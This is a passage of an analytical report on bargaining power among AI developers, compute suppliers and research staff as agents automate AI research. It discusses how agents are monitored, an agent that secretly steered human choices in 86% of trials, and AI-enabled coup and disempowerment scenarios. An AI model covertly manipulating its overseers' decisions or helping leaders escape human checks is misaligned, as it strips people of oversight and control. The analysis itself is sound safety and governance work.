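| Investor and developer | Investment | Linked purchases | Purchases per dollar invested |
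|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon and Anthropic, 2023–24 | $8 billion | at least $4 billion | at least $0.50 |
| Microsoft and Anthropic, 2025 | up to $5 billion | $30 billion | at least $6 |
| Amazon and OpenAI, 2026 | up to $50 billion | $100 billion | at least $2 |
| Amazon and Anthropic, 2026 | up to $25 billion | over $100 billion | over $4 |

(AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* gives the Microsoft figures. The first row comes from the FTC staff, who note that the $4 billion excludes any promise attached to Amazon's second investment.) The investments in the later deals therefore pay for only part of the purchases. OpenAI and Anthropic have to get the rest from customers or other investors, which will be harder if they slow their own growth.

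Lenders also help supply compute. Augment Pulse describes a debt deal of roughly $36 billion, arranged by Apollo and Blackstone, in which a separate company buys Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic. The lenders get no share of Anthropic's profits, so they mainly want it to keep making its lease payments.

A compute supplier that owns a large stake in a developer earns more from both its sales and its shares when the developer grows, so it has little financial reason to ask the developer to slow down.

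### How dependent is each side?

In January 2026 Microsoft told investors that its commercial backlog, the contracted sales it had not yet delivered, had reached $625 billion, and that about 45% of it came from OpenAI. That share is about $281 billion, or roughly 42% of OpenAI's $665 billion of purchase commitments. OpenAI's share of Microsoft's backlog is therefore close to Microsoft's share of OpenAI's commitments, although the figures come from slightly different dates and commitments are only a stand-in for machines actually running.

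Although the shares are equal, a split would endanger OpenAI more than Microsoft. Prior (2026) reports that Microsoft booked $24.1 billion of revenue from OpenAI in the year to June 2026, which is less than a tenth of its total. If OpenAI left, Microsoft would lose much of its expected growth and would have to find new tenants for its data centres. Its AI business would suffer badly, because around 70% of it depends entirely on OpenAI (Corden, 2026), but Microsoft would still have Windows and Office. If Microsoft switched off OpenAI's machines, many of OpenAI's customers would notice the same day.

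OpenAI also owed Microsoft $6.0 billion at the end of June, about three months of payments at that year's rate. A supplier can press a customer to pay, but it also risks losing the money if the customer fails.

SpaceX depends far more on its customers. At full delivery, Anthropic will pay it about $37 billion a year and Google about $11 billion, together nearly all of the $50 billion that Musk mentioned. Anthropic's share is about three-quarters. *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the two customers now bring in more than half of SpaceX's revenue. SpaceX in turn accounts for about 30% of Anthropic's commitments to its four largest suppliers. Suddenly ending their contract would therefore hurt both SpaceX and Anthropic badly, so a threat by either to do so is less believable than the 90-day clause suggests.

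### Launch dates and confidential information

The FTC staff found that cloud companies had obtained contractual rights from their partners as well as orders. In at least one partnership, the developer could not release a new model through its own service before launching it on its partner's cloud. A cloud company that wasn't ready could therefore delay a launch, but the term didn't let it force an earlier one. At least one partnership also entitled the cloud company to advance notice of important decisions.

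The cloud companies learned a lot about developers that compete with them. At least one had access to its partner's confidential sales figures, and one planned to train its own models on the output of its partner's models. One described its partnership as a "bridge" until its own model was good enough. A developer that hands over this kind of knowledge becomes easier to replace, which weakens its position in the next negotiation.

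The FTC staff removed the names from their report, so outsiders can't tell which company obtained what. They gathered evidence up to September 2024 and did not judge whether anyone had broken the law. Ferguson (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, supported the report only in part. He became the agency's chairman three days later. Microsoft relaxed its restrictions on OpenAI the day after that, but the Stargate project, which needed the change, is a likelier reason than the report.

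### Safety and use policy

No supplier is known to have threatened during these negotiations to withhold compute unless a developer changed its safety practices or its rules on how customers may use its models. The public disputes were about price, capacity and sales. Most of the contracts are confidential, so a private threat could have gone unnoticed.

The closest case to a compute supplier forcing a developer to act is from June 2026, when Amazon's chief executive reportedly raised his security concerns about Anthropic's models with the US government. There is no sign that he threatened to cut off Anthropic's compute.

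Cloud companies have enforced rules on smaller customers. In January 2021 Amazon suspended the social network Parler, saying that Parler had failed to remove posts that encouraged violence. Parler was offline for about a month. The suspension cost Amazon little, but suspending a customer that had promised it $100 billion would be a much harder decision.

SpaceX is an unusual compute supplier because Musk has strong opinions about AI safety and a rival model to sell. Begeek's *Elon Musk change de ton face à Anthropic* (2026) reports that after years of attacking Anthropic, he promised in July 2026 not to sabotage it. Anthropic has to rely on that promise and on SpaceX's need for the rent, because SpaceX can end the contract without giving a reason.

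### Google's own chips

Google DeepMind faces much less of this pressure. Its parent, Alphabet, owns the data centres and designs the chips (tensor processing units) that Google uses to train and run its Gemini models, so no outside cloud company can demand exclusive sales rights or a share of Google's revenue in return for compute. Meta and xAI also have their own data centres, but they buy most of their chips from Nvidia.

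Even Google can't meet all its computing needs itself. It rents machines from SpaceX for $920 million a month and, from 2027, can end the deal with 90 days' notice, according to a SpaceX filing cited in *Musk Says Google Wants More SpaceX Compute* (Kowalski, 2026). Musk says Google wants to rent more. But a year's rent is about an eighth of the $91 billion that Alphabet spent on data centres and other capital investment in 2025, so losing the machines would be little more than a nuisance. Google also still needs TSMC to manufacture its chips.

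Alphabet has to divide its chips between DeepMind and outside customers, including DeepMind's competitor Anthropic, so DeepMind's leaders still have to ask Alphabet's management for compute. The same management sets their budget and can replace them.

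## How much of the companies' own research does AI now do?

Frontier AI developers use part of their compute to run AI agents that do work their researchers used to do. In August 2026 Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, separate three kinds of work that a developer can hand over to agents:

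| Kind of work | Examples | Who does it now |
|---|---|---|
| Carrying out tasks | Writing research code, preparing training data, running experiments | Mostly agents, under human direction |
| Reviewing | Checking code and results, watching agents for harmful behaviour | AI does nearly all the monitoring for harm; less is public about checks on quality |
| Deciding | Choosing research questions, approving a large training run or a release | People, though agents now design some experiments |

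Nearly all the evidence comes from Anthropic and OpenAI, which choose what to publish and use different methods to measure AI's share of the work. Pistillo and colleagues want governments to require fuller disclosure, so they have a reason to stress how fast AI is taking over the research.

### Carrying out tasks

Agents now do almost all of the coding. Claude wrote only a few per cent of the code merged into Anthropic's shared codebase before the company released a preview of its programming agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. The share passed 80% in May 2026, according to *When AI Builds Itself*, an Anthropic document by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark that The State of AI cites. By November it was over 90%, according to an Anthropic statement that Pistillo and colleagues quote.

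This share is based on who wrote the final text, so an engineer who tells an agent what to build, rejects two attempts and accepts the third counts as having written none of the code.

Anthropic tried to measure research work more directly in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which it published in September. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 broad and narrow categories. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task and how much AI contributed. A separate Claude model graded the answers on a six-level scale devised by the research group Epoch AI. The top three levels are:

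- **AI collaborates:** agents do large parts of a task under close direction, while people make the choices and fit the parts together.
- **AI leads:** agents do most of a task from start to finish after a general request, while people supervise, correct and approve.
- **Full autonomy:** agents do the task without people.

In August Claude led 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. Close collaboration was still the usual arrangement, covering roughly two-thirds of the work, and more than 90% was at the "collaborates" level or higher. Anthropic found no category in which Claude worked with full autonomy.

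Claude can therefore have "led" a task that a person chose and checked. Suppose a researcher notices that a training run has slowed down and asks Claude to find out why. Claude finds the fault and writes a fix, which the researcher approves. Claude led that task, even though the work would not have started without the researcher.

The rise from under 1% to 26% may also overstate the underlying change, though its direction is much more certain than its size. If agents in February were already doing just under half of many tasks, a modest improvement would have moved their share of all those tasks above half at once. Claude also did both the investigating and the grading, so any tendency to overrate its own contribution would affect the result twice.

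OpenAI's *Research Acceleration: The Jagged Frontier*, which Pistillo and colleagues cite, reports that the company's research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every human workday in November. OpenAI also reports how often agents succeed at each type of research task, but not how much of the work they lead, so it has no equivalent of Anthropic's 26%.

### Anthropic's study of its own workforce

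The most detailed account of how agents have affected a developer's staff also comes from Anthropic. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) draws on employment records, logs of AI use, staff surveys, calendars, Slack activity, interviewers' scorecards, measures of output in several jobs, and interviews with 17 employees.

By August, the agents that employees directed were working six hours for every hour an employee worked, and 19 hours in the research departments. Agents running at the same time are counted separately, so three agents that each work for an hour count as three hours. The ratios assume that every employee works 40 hours a week, which is probably too low for Anthropic and would make the ratios too high. On the other hand, they leave out agents that run without an employee directing them. The research ratio is more than three times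 OpenAI's 5.7, but that may reflect different counting rules as much as differences in how much employees use agents.

Agents also spent about 80% of the time in interactive sessions waiting for a person. One employee's complaint about this became the headline of Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*. Even non-technical employees would need half the working week, or 20 hours, just to read everything their agents wrote. At the assumed reading speed of 250 words a minute, that is 300,000 words, or about three novels a week.

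The waiting limits how much a company can gain from faster agents. Take a session that lasts ten hours, with two hours of work by the agent and eight of waiting:

| Change | Agent works | Agent waits | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| Agent works twice as fast | 1 | 8 | 9 |
| People answer twice as fast | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Agent never waits for people | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Computer scientists call the general rule Amdahl's law. If a share p of the time becomes s times faster, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

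1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here the agent's share is 0.2, so even an infinitely fast agent would make the session only 1.25 times as fast (1/0.8). Removing the waiting would make it five times as fast. Pistillo and colleagues argue that this gives companies a growing incentive to take people out of the process, because each human step takes up a larger share of the total time as the other steps get faster.

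That argument assumes the waiting holds the company back. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, points out that the study never discusses whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. An engineer with ten sessions open can answer only one at a time, so nine may be waiting while useful work goes on in the tenth. Similarly, a taxi company with more cars than drivers loses nothing by leaving some idle if the cars are cheap.

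Employees now spend more of their effort managing agents. The share of sampled chat summaries about "meta-work", such as writing instructions for agents or building tools to monitor them, rose from 10% to 22%. Meetings take up 20% more of the median employee's time than a year earlier, though some of the increase comes from the company's growth.

### Fewer juniors among the new hires

Junior staff fell from 27% of Anthropic's technical hires in early 2025 to 9% by mid-2026, and their share of all its technical staff fell from 21% to 14%.

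These shares are for a company that tripled in size within a year. If its technical departments also tripled, then for every 100 technical staff at the start, 21 of them junior, there would now be 300, 42 of them junior. The number of juniors would have doubled while their share fell by a third. So far, then, Anthropic is hiring many more people, and more experienced ones, rather than replacing its junior engineers with agents.

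AI is probably part of the reason the junior share fell in Anthropic's technical departments. In January 2026, teams that used Claude heavily began to question whether they needed junior hires, and in April the engineering and research departments made junior hiring a lower priority. In a survey that month, about a third of machine-learning managers and a fifth of software managers said they had hired fewer people because of AI. The junior share barely changed outside the technical departments, which is evidence against a company-wide preference for experience. But Anthropic also became richer and better known over the same period, so it could attract senior engineers who might have turned it down in 2024.

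### Engineers with and without agents

Engineers made about five times as many commits, or saved sets of code changes, as they had in December 2025. To find out how much of this increase came from AI agents, Wilmers and colleagues compared the change in output of each of 192 engineers who adopted agents with the change among 74 who did not, over the same months. They dated adoption to the first month in which an engineer used agent sessions at least five times.

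In an invented example, an adopter goes from 100 lines of code a week to 250, while a non-adopter goes from 100 to 130. The method attributes 30 of the adopter's 150 extra lines to whatever affected both engineers, such as a new product deadline, and the other 120 to the agents. Comparing each engineer with their own past also accounts for lasting differences between people.

In the real data, adopters added much more code after they started using agents. But engineers chose when to adopt, as the authors acknowledge. If the engineer in the example started using agents because she was beginning a project that needed a lot of new code, she would have written more anyway, and the extra code would be wrongly attributed to the agents. Non-adopters are also an unusual group at a company that encourages everyone to use Claude. Some may do work that agents handle badly, in which case the result is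 weak evidence of how agents would affect their output.

To check whether more code meant worse code, the authors compared agent-written and human-written code that the same person had committed in the same month to the same part of the codebase. Staff deleted or reversed the two at similar rates. This careful comparison is good evidence against the idea that agents mostly produce rubbish. But it can't detect faults that nobody has noticed, and people will notice fewer faults when they have too much code to read.

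Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026) summarises a Guardian article in which outside researchers question the study's motives and framing. Anthropic published the study while preparing to list its shares, and it sells the product whose effects it was measuring. It released totals and charts but not the underlying data, so nobody else can repeat the analysis. Still, the study dwells on idle agents and employees who can't keep up with them, which a company that only wanted to advertise would be unlikely to do. The estimates of AI's effect deserve more doubt than the hiring figures, which are simple counts, because the estimates depend on choices about what to compare.

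### Reviewing the results

Other AI systems now do most of the monitoring of agents for dangerous or forbidden behaviour. At Anthropic, one system checks actions before they happen. In August it examined more than a billion agent decisions and blocked about one in 47,000, IT之家 reports. Another system reads transcripts afterwards and flags about 100,000 a week. People review the 50 or so that seem most urgent.

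The flags amount to one or two in every thousand transcripts, so agents must produce between 50 million and 100 million transcripts a week. People on the safety review team therefore read between one in a million and one in two million of them. Pistillo and colleagues calculate from OpenAI's figures for its coding agents that its monitors escalate between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000 transcripts for review.

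These numbers cover only dedicated safety review. The employee who asked for a piece of work normally looks at the result too, so people see more than a millionth of what agents do. An agent that spends most of its time waiting for a person is clearly getting some human attention. But employees may not check the work carefully. One company has admitted that its teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand, and Anthropic has not thoroughly tested how well its human reviewers catch problems.

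People can also be slow to act after they have seen a problem. In an incident OpenAI disclosed in September, its monitoring system flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began looking at it three minutes later. OpenAI stopped the run two and a half hours after that.

Agents have also taken over part of the testing of new models. They build test data and environments, and they filter and summarise the results before people read them. A manager who approves a model based on such a summary is relying on AI for both the test and the report of its results.

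### Deciding what to do next

People still hold most of the authority over research. Pistillo and colleagues divide decisions into setting direction (choosing questions and experiments) and authorising steps that would be costly or hard to reverse, such as starting an expensive training run, releasing a model or relaxing the monitoring of agents. Chief executives, chief scientists and safety committees now make these decisions.

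Agents now do more to set the direction of research. In one Anthropic project, they designed every experiment, and people provided little beyond the overall aim. This was only one project, but a company-wide average can hide others like it. For example, Claude would lead about a quarter of tasks on average whether it led a quarter of the tasks in every project or every task in a quarter of projects and none in the rest. In the second case, some projects would already be running with very little human input.

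Keeping the power to approve a decision is also different from making it. In a trial that Pistillo and colleagues cite, people chose the option that their AI agent was secretly trying to promote 86% of the time. An experienced research director should be harder to steer than a trial participant. But a director who has time to read only the agent's recommendation, and not the work behind it, has little basis for rejecting it.

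As AI agents do more of its research, Anthropic is considering a rule that people must review and approve certain decisions. It has not yet said which ones.

### When the companies expect to automate the rest

In October 2025, Sam Altman set OpenAI the goals of building an intern-level AI research assistant by September 2026 and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. Pistillo and colleagues report that frontier companies expect people to be out of the research process entirely between 2027 and 2028, citing a September 2026 document from OpenAI and a May issue of Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark's personal newsletter. Clark is well placed to judge, but his newsletter is not a statement of Anthropic's plans.

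Anthropic has announced that it may soon meet its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". Its staff as a whole are a little more cautious than the forecasters with the shortest timelines. In the company's survey, they expected AI to be able to do 75% of their work in four years (by 2030), though many of them do jobs other than research.

These forecasts combine the question of whether agents will be able to direct research with the question of whether companies will let them. Agents may become able to choose a research programme in 2027, but a company could still require people to approve every large training run in 2030. OpenAI acknowledges that it does not yet know how to automate the whole process safely. Whether it would wait until it knows how depends on its leaders and competitors as well as on the technology.

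### Why hours and lines of code don't show who is replaceable

Agent hours can overstate how much human labor AI replaces, because companies can easily run more agents, and much of what agents do is work that a company would not have paid people to do. OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents for 88 hours to resolve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. If all of them worked throughout, they put in 880,000 hours, or roughly 440 years of full-time human work. That does not mean OpenAI could now do without 440 mathematicians, since it had never employed them.

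More activity doesn't bring a proportional increase in progress either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, and that its internal AI was probably contributing. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing AI twice as quickly as a year ago, omitting the restriction to well-specified tasks. By comparison, commits per engineer at Anthropic rose fivefold, and agents came to work six times as many hours as people. The periods don't match exactly, but the gap is large. Anthropic also tripled its staff, so agents may not account for the whole doubling.

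METR could not publish most of the evidence it found most informative because Anthropic redacted it to avoid helping competitors. Even people who had seen all of that evidence could interpret much of it in several ways. The factor of two is still more useful than a count of commits because it describes the models that the research produced.

The share of code that AI writes is also a poor measure because it is already near its ceiling. It can rise from 90% to 99% while the remaining human work stays just as essential. Suppose agents write 95% of the code for each of two hypothetical teams of ten people. One team adapts a finished model to new languages, following a fully documented routine. The other decides which of a hundred ideas for the next model deserve a month of scarce compute. If both teams resigned, the company could put new people in charge of the first team's agents within a week.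 The second team's agents would keep producing code, but much of it would test the wrong ideas.

To measure how replaceable its researchers are, and so how much leverage a threat to leave gives them, a company would have to observe how work goes without them. It could compare the results of projects whose researchers were away for a month with those of similar projects whose researchers stayed. It could also hand a team's agents to newcomers and measure how long the newcomers took to catch up. Anthropic's figure for waiting time comes closest to such a test, since it shows that agents soon stop and ask for a person. It doesn't show whether the agents need a particular researcher or whether anyone with a few weeks' training would do.

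## Does staff leverage shrink as AI takes over the research?

Employees' threats to leave can win concessions only while the company would suffer without them. If AI agents could carry on the research, a chief executive or a board could let the staff go and lose little. Developers have a strong reason to work towards this, because the scarcity that gives researchers leverage also makes them the employees a company would gain most by replacing. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) points out that a company can use its best models to automate its own researchers, its scarcest and most valuable labour, and so pull further ahead of competitors.

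### If leaders no longer need people

Even dictators depend on soldiers, officials and workers, which spreads power through a society. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, considers what could happen if leaders replaced all these people with AI systems loyal only to the leaders. Strikes and civil disobedience might stop working, because AI could do the strikers' jobs. A leader could later replace even the allies who had helped.

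In one of the report's imagined cases, managers at an AI company build a system to replace senior engineers and train it to follow any legal instruction. Some engineers want it to refuse instructions that are legal but unethical, but the managers argue that this would harm productivity, and they win. The company then has a workforce that will carry out orders its engineers might have refused.

The authors expect pressure to make AI follow the law and ethical rules, so they don't expect it to obey leaders blindly by default. They are also writing about AI that surpasses top human experts, whereas Anthropic's agents still spend most of each interactive session waiting for a person.

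*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) makes a broader argument that doesn't require anyone to plan a seizure of power. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI gradually took over those roles, institutions would have less reason to look after people, even if each replacement seemed sensible at the time.

*AI & Jobs*, an essay on Anton Leicht's website, suggests that institutions would keep working for a while after people lost their economic leverage, out of habit and shared values. They would then decay, and people would have no leverage left to restore them. An AI company could similarly keep its whistleblower hotline and safety committee for years after its staff had lost the power to insist on them, as Google kept its pledge on AI weapons for years after the protests that won it. The essay expresses doubt that full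 automation is coming and predicts that people will keep an advantage in some kinds of work.

### What automation does to the bargain

The answer is less clear for a company that still needs some of its researchers. In the earlier bargaining formula, a company is worth V with its research team and F (its fallback) without it, and the team could earn o elsewhere. If the two sides split the surplus evenly, the team gets (V − F + o)/2. In the table, o is always 40. The last column shows how much worse off the company would be without the team, after subtracting the pay it would save.

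| Case | V | F | Team gets | Company's loss if the team leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 100 | 30 | 55 | 15 |
| Agents can cover more of the team's work | 100 | 55 | 42.5 | 2.5 |
| Agents also make the team far more productive | 200 | 60 | 90 | 50 |
| Agents can do everything the team does | 200 | 200 | no deal | 0 |

When agents can cover more of the team's work but add no value, the team still earns more than a rival would pay, but the company would lose little if the team left. Suppose the team demanded a delayed launch that cost the company 10, with no cut in pay. Before automation, the company would have agreed, because losing the team would have cost it 15. Now it would let the team go, because losing the team would cost it less than 10.

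If agents also make the team far more productive, the company's fallback doubles from 30 to 60, but its value with the team rises by much more, so losing the team would do more harm than before. With a fixed outside offer, the team's leverage falls only when the gap between the company's value with the team (V) and its fallback (F) narrows. Once that gap drops below 40, the team is worth more to a rival and the bargain ends.

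Pay is a poor guide to staff leverage. If an outside offer acts only as a floor, as Binmore, Shaked and Sutton argued, the team's pay stays at its pre-automation level of 40 when agents can cover more of its work, even though the team is easier to replace. It rises to 70 when agents also make the team more productive. Researchers could therefore go on earning millions after losing most of their influence over policy.

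Rivals' offers to the team would probably change too if every developer automated at once. Suppose rivals offered only 10, and the company was worth 100 with the team and 55 without it. The team would get 27.5 by staying, 17.5 more than by leaving, so the company would have good reason to treat a threat to leave over policy as a bluff.

So far, Anthropic looks most like the company whose agents make its staff more valuable. It tripled its workforce within a year while agents took over nearly all the coding. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, reported that Anthropic expected to list at a valuation of $1.8 trillion to $2.0 trillion. Mowshowitz puts its revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, so that valuation was 27 to 30 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. Investors who pay that much are paying mainly for growth. Much of that growth depends on models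 Anthropic has not yet built, so the company would be worth far less if it could only sell its current ones.

Those investors are also funding the work that will eventually replace the staff. In Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic's core business plan is to "close the loop", meaning to have AI improve itself, and the company warns that it will lose to rivals if it doesn't.

### Why the last human tasks can become more valuable

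Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and one researcher spends 10 of them choosing experiments and interpreting the results. If she leaves and her replacement needs twice as long for that work, the project takes 110 days.

Now suppose agents take over the other 90 days of work and do it 100 times as fast, in 0.9 days. The project takes 10.9 days with her and 20.9 with her replacement, so losing her nearly doubles its length. Amdahl's law again limits the speedup. With her, the agents make the project 9.2 times as fast, and even infinitely fast agents could make it at most 10 times as fast while her part still took 10 days.

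Her advantage lasts only while her part takes up much of the project's total time. If agents learned to do nearly all of her part and left her a tenth of a day's work, the project would take about 1.1 days with her and 1.2 with her replacement. Losing her would again delay the project by only 9%.

A company can also move people to whatever work the agents can't do. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) includes this in a model of AI research. It divides research into many tasks, some of which only people can do, and assumes that extra work on one task only partly makes up for neglecting another. The table puts invented numbers into the paper's formula for a company with 100 researchers and enough compute to run AI equal to another 10,000. It gives output as a multiple of what one researcher could produce without AI.

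| Share of tasks AI can do | Total research output | Extra output from one more researcher |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 1 |
| 50% | about 550 | about 5 |
| 90% | about 6,800 | about 23 |
| 99% | about 10,100 | about 1 |

An extra researcher is most valuable when AI can do most of the tasks but not nearly all of them, because the shortage of people then slows thousands of agents. When AI can do 99% of the tasks, the 100 researchers have so little left to do that they no longer slow the agents down, and adding another researcher is worth no more than adding another AI worker.

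But if all 100 researchers left, research in this model would stop even if AI did 99% of it, because nobody could do the remaining 1%. One resignation would reduce output by only about a ten-thousandth, so individual leverage can disappear long before collective leverage does. A real company would not be quite so helpless, because it could hire newcomers or let agents do the remaining tasks badly, and it would still earn money from its existing models.

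Researchers' leverage may not last long. In 80% of Tadepalli's simulations, progress depended more on how much work AI could do with a fixed amount of compute than on how many tasks were left to people. In 49% of the simulations, AI research kept accelerating without more people or chips. His estimates are very uncertain, and his model leaves out the compute needed for experiments.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) reach a more cautious result in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They calculate that a one-point gain on an index of AI capabilities would have to raise research productivity by at least 15% for progress to accelerate by itself. Since companies began using coding agents, a one-point gain has raised productivity by about 9%, though this figure has risen lately. They also list human labour as a possible bottleneck if agents lack "taste", the judgement to pick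 promising ideas. If the acceleration did begin, a company that badly needed its last researchers might hardly need them within months, before they had agreed on what to ask for.

### Can a company replace researchers with compute?

A developer that lost researchers might make up for them by running more experiments. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate how well this works. They looked at how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese developer DeepSeek divided their resources between staff and compute from 2014 to 2024.

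Over that period compute became much cheaper relative to wages. If companies responded by using far more compute per researcher, that suggests one can replace the other. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. At an elasticity of 2, a 1% rise in wages relative to the price of compute leads companies to use about 2% more compute per researcher. At 0, they don't change the mix, because more of one input is useless without more of the other.

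Whitfill and Wu's first version gave an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, which makes compute a good substitute for researchers. Their second version gave −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that compute can't replace researchers at all.

The difference matters a great deal in a walkout. Suppose researchers and compute start out equally important and the amount of compute stays the same:

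| Researchers who leave | Fall in research output, elasticity 2.58 | Fall in research output, elasticity 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 27% | 50% |
| All | 68% | 100% |

The two estimates differ because the first counts raw compute, while the second counts how many experiments a company could run at close to the size of its best models, on the theory that small experiments don't reveal enough about large models. If the price of compute falls to a tenth but the best models need 100 times as much of it, a full-size experiment costs ten times as much as before.

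Companies spent a growing share of their money on this input. By the first measure it was getting cheaper, so they spent as they would if it could replace staff. By the second it was getting more expensive, which suggests that they couldn't do without it.

Whitfill and Wu don't claim to know which version is right. The first uses better data. But accounting for the size of the companies' training runs completely changed the answer, which should not have happened if raw compute were the correct measure.

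The data are also thin, with only 27 observations, each for one company in one year, and headcounts that include sales and office staff. Nobody outside the companies knew how much compute went to research, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always a third of what went to training, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate for OpenAI in 2024, in which nine times as much research compute went to experiments as to final training runs. A wrong ratio would not distort the results if the true ratio had stayed constant, but such a wide gap between estimates gives little reason to think it did. Whitfill and Wu are among Cunningham's co-authors, and in their joint paper they call the earlier findings inconclusive.

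Whitfill and Wu ask whether a company can replace experiments with thinking, and vice versa, whoever does the thinking. Neither version measures how well AI agents replace people, because the analysis assumes that AI did none of the thinking before 2025. If thinking and experiments can't replace each other, researchers have strong leverage for as long as only people can do the thinking. Once agents can do it too, ideas become plentiful and there aren't enough machines to test them, which helps whoever owns the machines.

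### Who would keep leverage?

Junior staff would lose leverage first, though few of them ever had much individually. In November 2023 they helped make the walkout threat nearly unanimous, and a company with fewer juniors has fewer people who could sign such a letter. It also trains fewer future experts, which could make today's senior researchers harder to replace in a few years, unless AI can do their work by then.

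The researchers who decide what to try next could gain a lot of leverage in the meantime. Suppose a research director's judgement keeps a tenth of her compute from being wasted. That judgement is worth $1 million a year if she directs $10 million of compute a year, and $100 million if agents let her direct $1 billion. The company would lose that advantage if she left, and a rival would pay well for it. But the company would also have a strong reason to train an AI system with judgement as good as hers.

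Safety researchers are more exposed because they have depended heavily on support from colleagues who build the models and whom the company can't easily lose. If AI agents replaced those colleagues, safety staff would lose their strongest allies, even if nobody had automated safety research itself.

A company that hands its research to AI agents has a greater need for people who can tell whether the agents are hiding something. An AI monitor may share the faults of the system it monitors, so human checks are hard to replace safely. But this need gives safety staff leverage only if the company's leaders, or someone with power over them, would refuse to continue the research without those checks. A leader who thinks the agents are safe will see little harm in losing staff who doubt it.

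Some employees have leverage because of the systems they control. Engineers who keep the data centres running, guard the models and hold the passwords for stopping or restarting agents could halt research within days if they all resigned. They would keep this leverage even if AI outperformed them at everything else, as long as the company gave that access only to people.

Managers can prepare for such a walkout by giving several people the same access and writing down the procedures. When US air traffic controllers went on strike in 1981, the government had a plan for running the system without them. It dismissed more than 11,000 strikers and kept a reduced flight schedule going with supervisors, controllers who had not joined the strike and military staff.

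### Is a small group easier to organise or to buy off?

Twenty people can meet in one room and find out what each of them would do. Each can also see that their own departure would matter, whereas someone in a group of 700 can leave the risk to others. Anthropic's seven founders left OpenAI and started a company together, which would have been much harder for 700 people.

A small group may also be cheaper to buy off. Suppose a company could survive a walkout of 700 people if it persuaded 200 of them to stay. At $5 million each, that would cost $1 billion. If only 20 people mattered and the company could manage with six, it could offer those six $100 million each and spend $600 million. It could make the offers privately, so that nobody knew who had accepted. Even cofounders sometimes split up, as they did at Thinking Machines.

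A researcher who already has $20 million in shares and strongly opposes a launch may turn down any bonus. But a company that needs fewer people can choose which ones to keep, and its leaders will probably prefer researchers who share their views. The researchers who object most may also resign early, as many of OpenAI's safety staff did in 2024. A small group of essential staff might therefore be much less likely than a large one to want to act against the company's leaders, even though it would find doing so easier.

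### Inside knowledge and public trust

An employee who is easy to replace can still know something damaging. Anthropic's research went on without Jacob Coxon, but his public warning drew a great deal of attention. Journalists and regulators listen to former staff because of what those people have seen and what they gave up, neither of which depends on how hard they are to replace.

Automation also weakens this kind of influence by reducing what employees see. An engineer who reads an agent's summary of training code may miss a change in the code's purpose that they would notice if they were writing it themselves. What former staff know goes out of date quickly when models change every few months, and a company can answer their warnings by saying it has since fixed the problem.

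Leaking also becomes riskier. A manager looking for the source of a news story has 500 suspects if 500 people knew about the incident, but only ten if agents did the work and ten people read the report. Someone who expects to lose their job to AI anyway has less to fear from dismissal, but may still have unvested shares to lose.

Job cuts could also change who holds the limited votes that Anthropic gives its employees. On Mowshowitz's reading, those votes can help the founders overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Fewer people would presumably hold them after the cuts, and managers would have chosen those people by deciding who kept their jobs.

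### Does dependence move to compute suppliers and investors?

AI agents run on compute, so a supplier that cut off a highly automated developer would take away its research workforce as well as its equipment. In 2023, researchers who lost access to compute could still have planned experiments and written code.

Developers already spend much more on compute than on people. Anthropic's compute cost $5.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to Tully. Later in the year, it spent somewhat more than $100,000 a month on each employee, or about $1.6 billion a quarter for 5,300 employees. On these figures, which are from slightly different dates, compute costs about three and a half times as much as staff. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that put researchers' pay at about a third of the cost of training a model.

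The stock of AI chips has also grown faster than the leading developers' staff. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that staff grew two- to threefold a year from 2023 to 2025, while the total stock of chips grew about 3.3-fold a year.

A large bill doesn't by itself give a supplier leverage, since the developer may be able to buy the same thing elsewhere. OpenAI's dependence on Microsoft in 2025 was more worrying. OpenAI spent $34 billion that year against revenue of $13 billion, according to *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026). *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, a newsletter from Cape Fear Advisors, reports that close to half of that spending went to Microsoft. OpenAI therefore paid Microsoft more than it received from all its customers, although part of the money was probably Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue. It has since signed large contracts with other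 suppliers.

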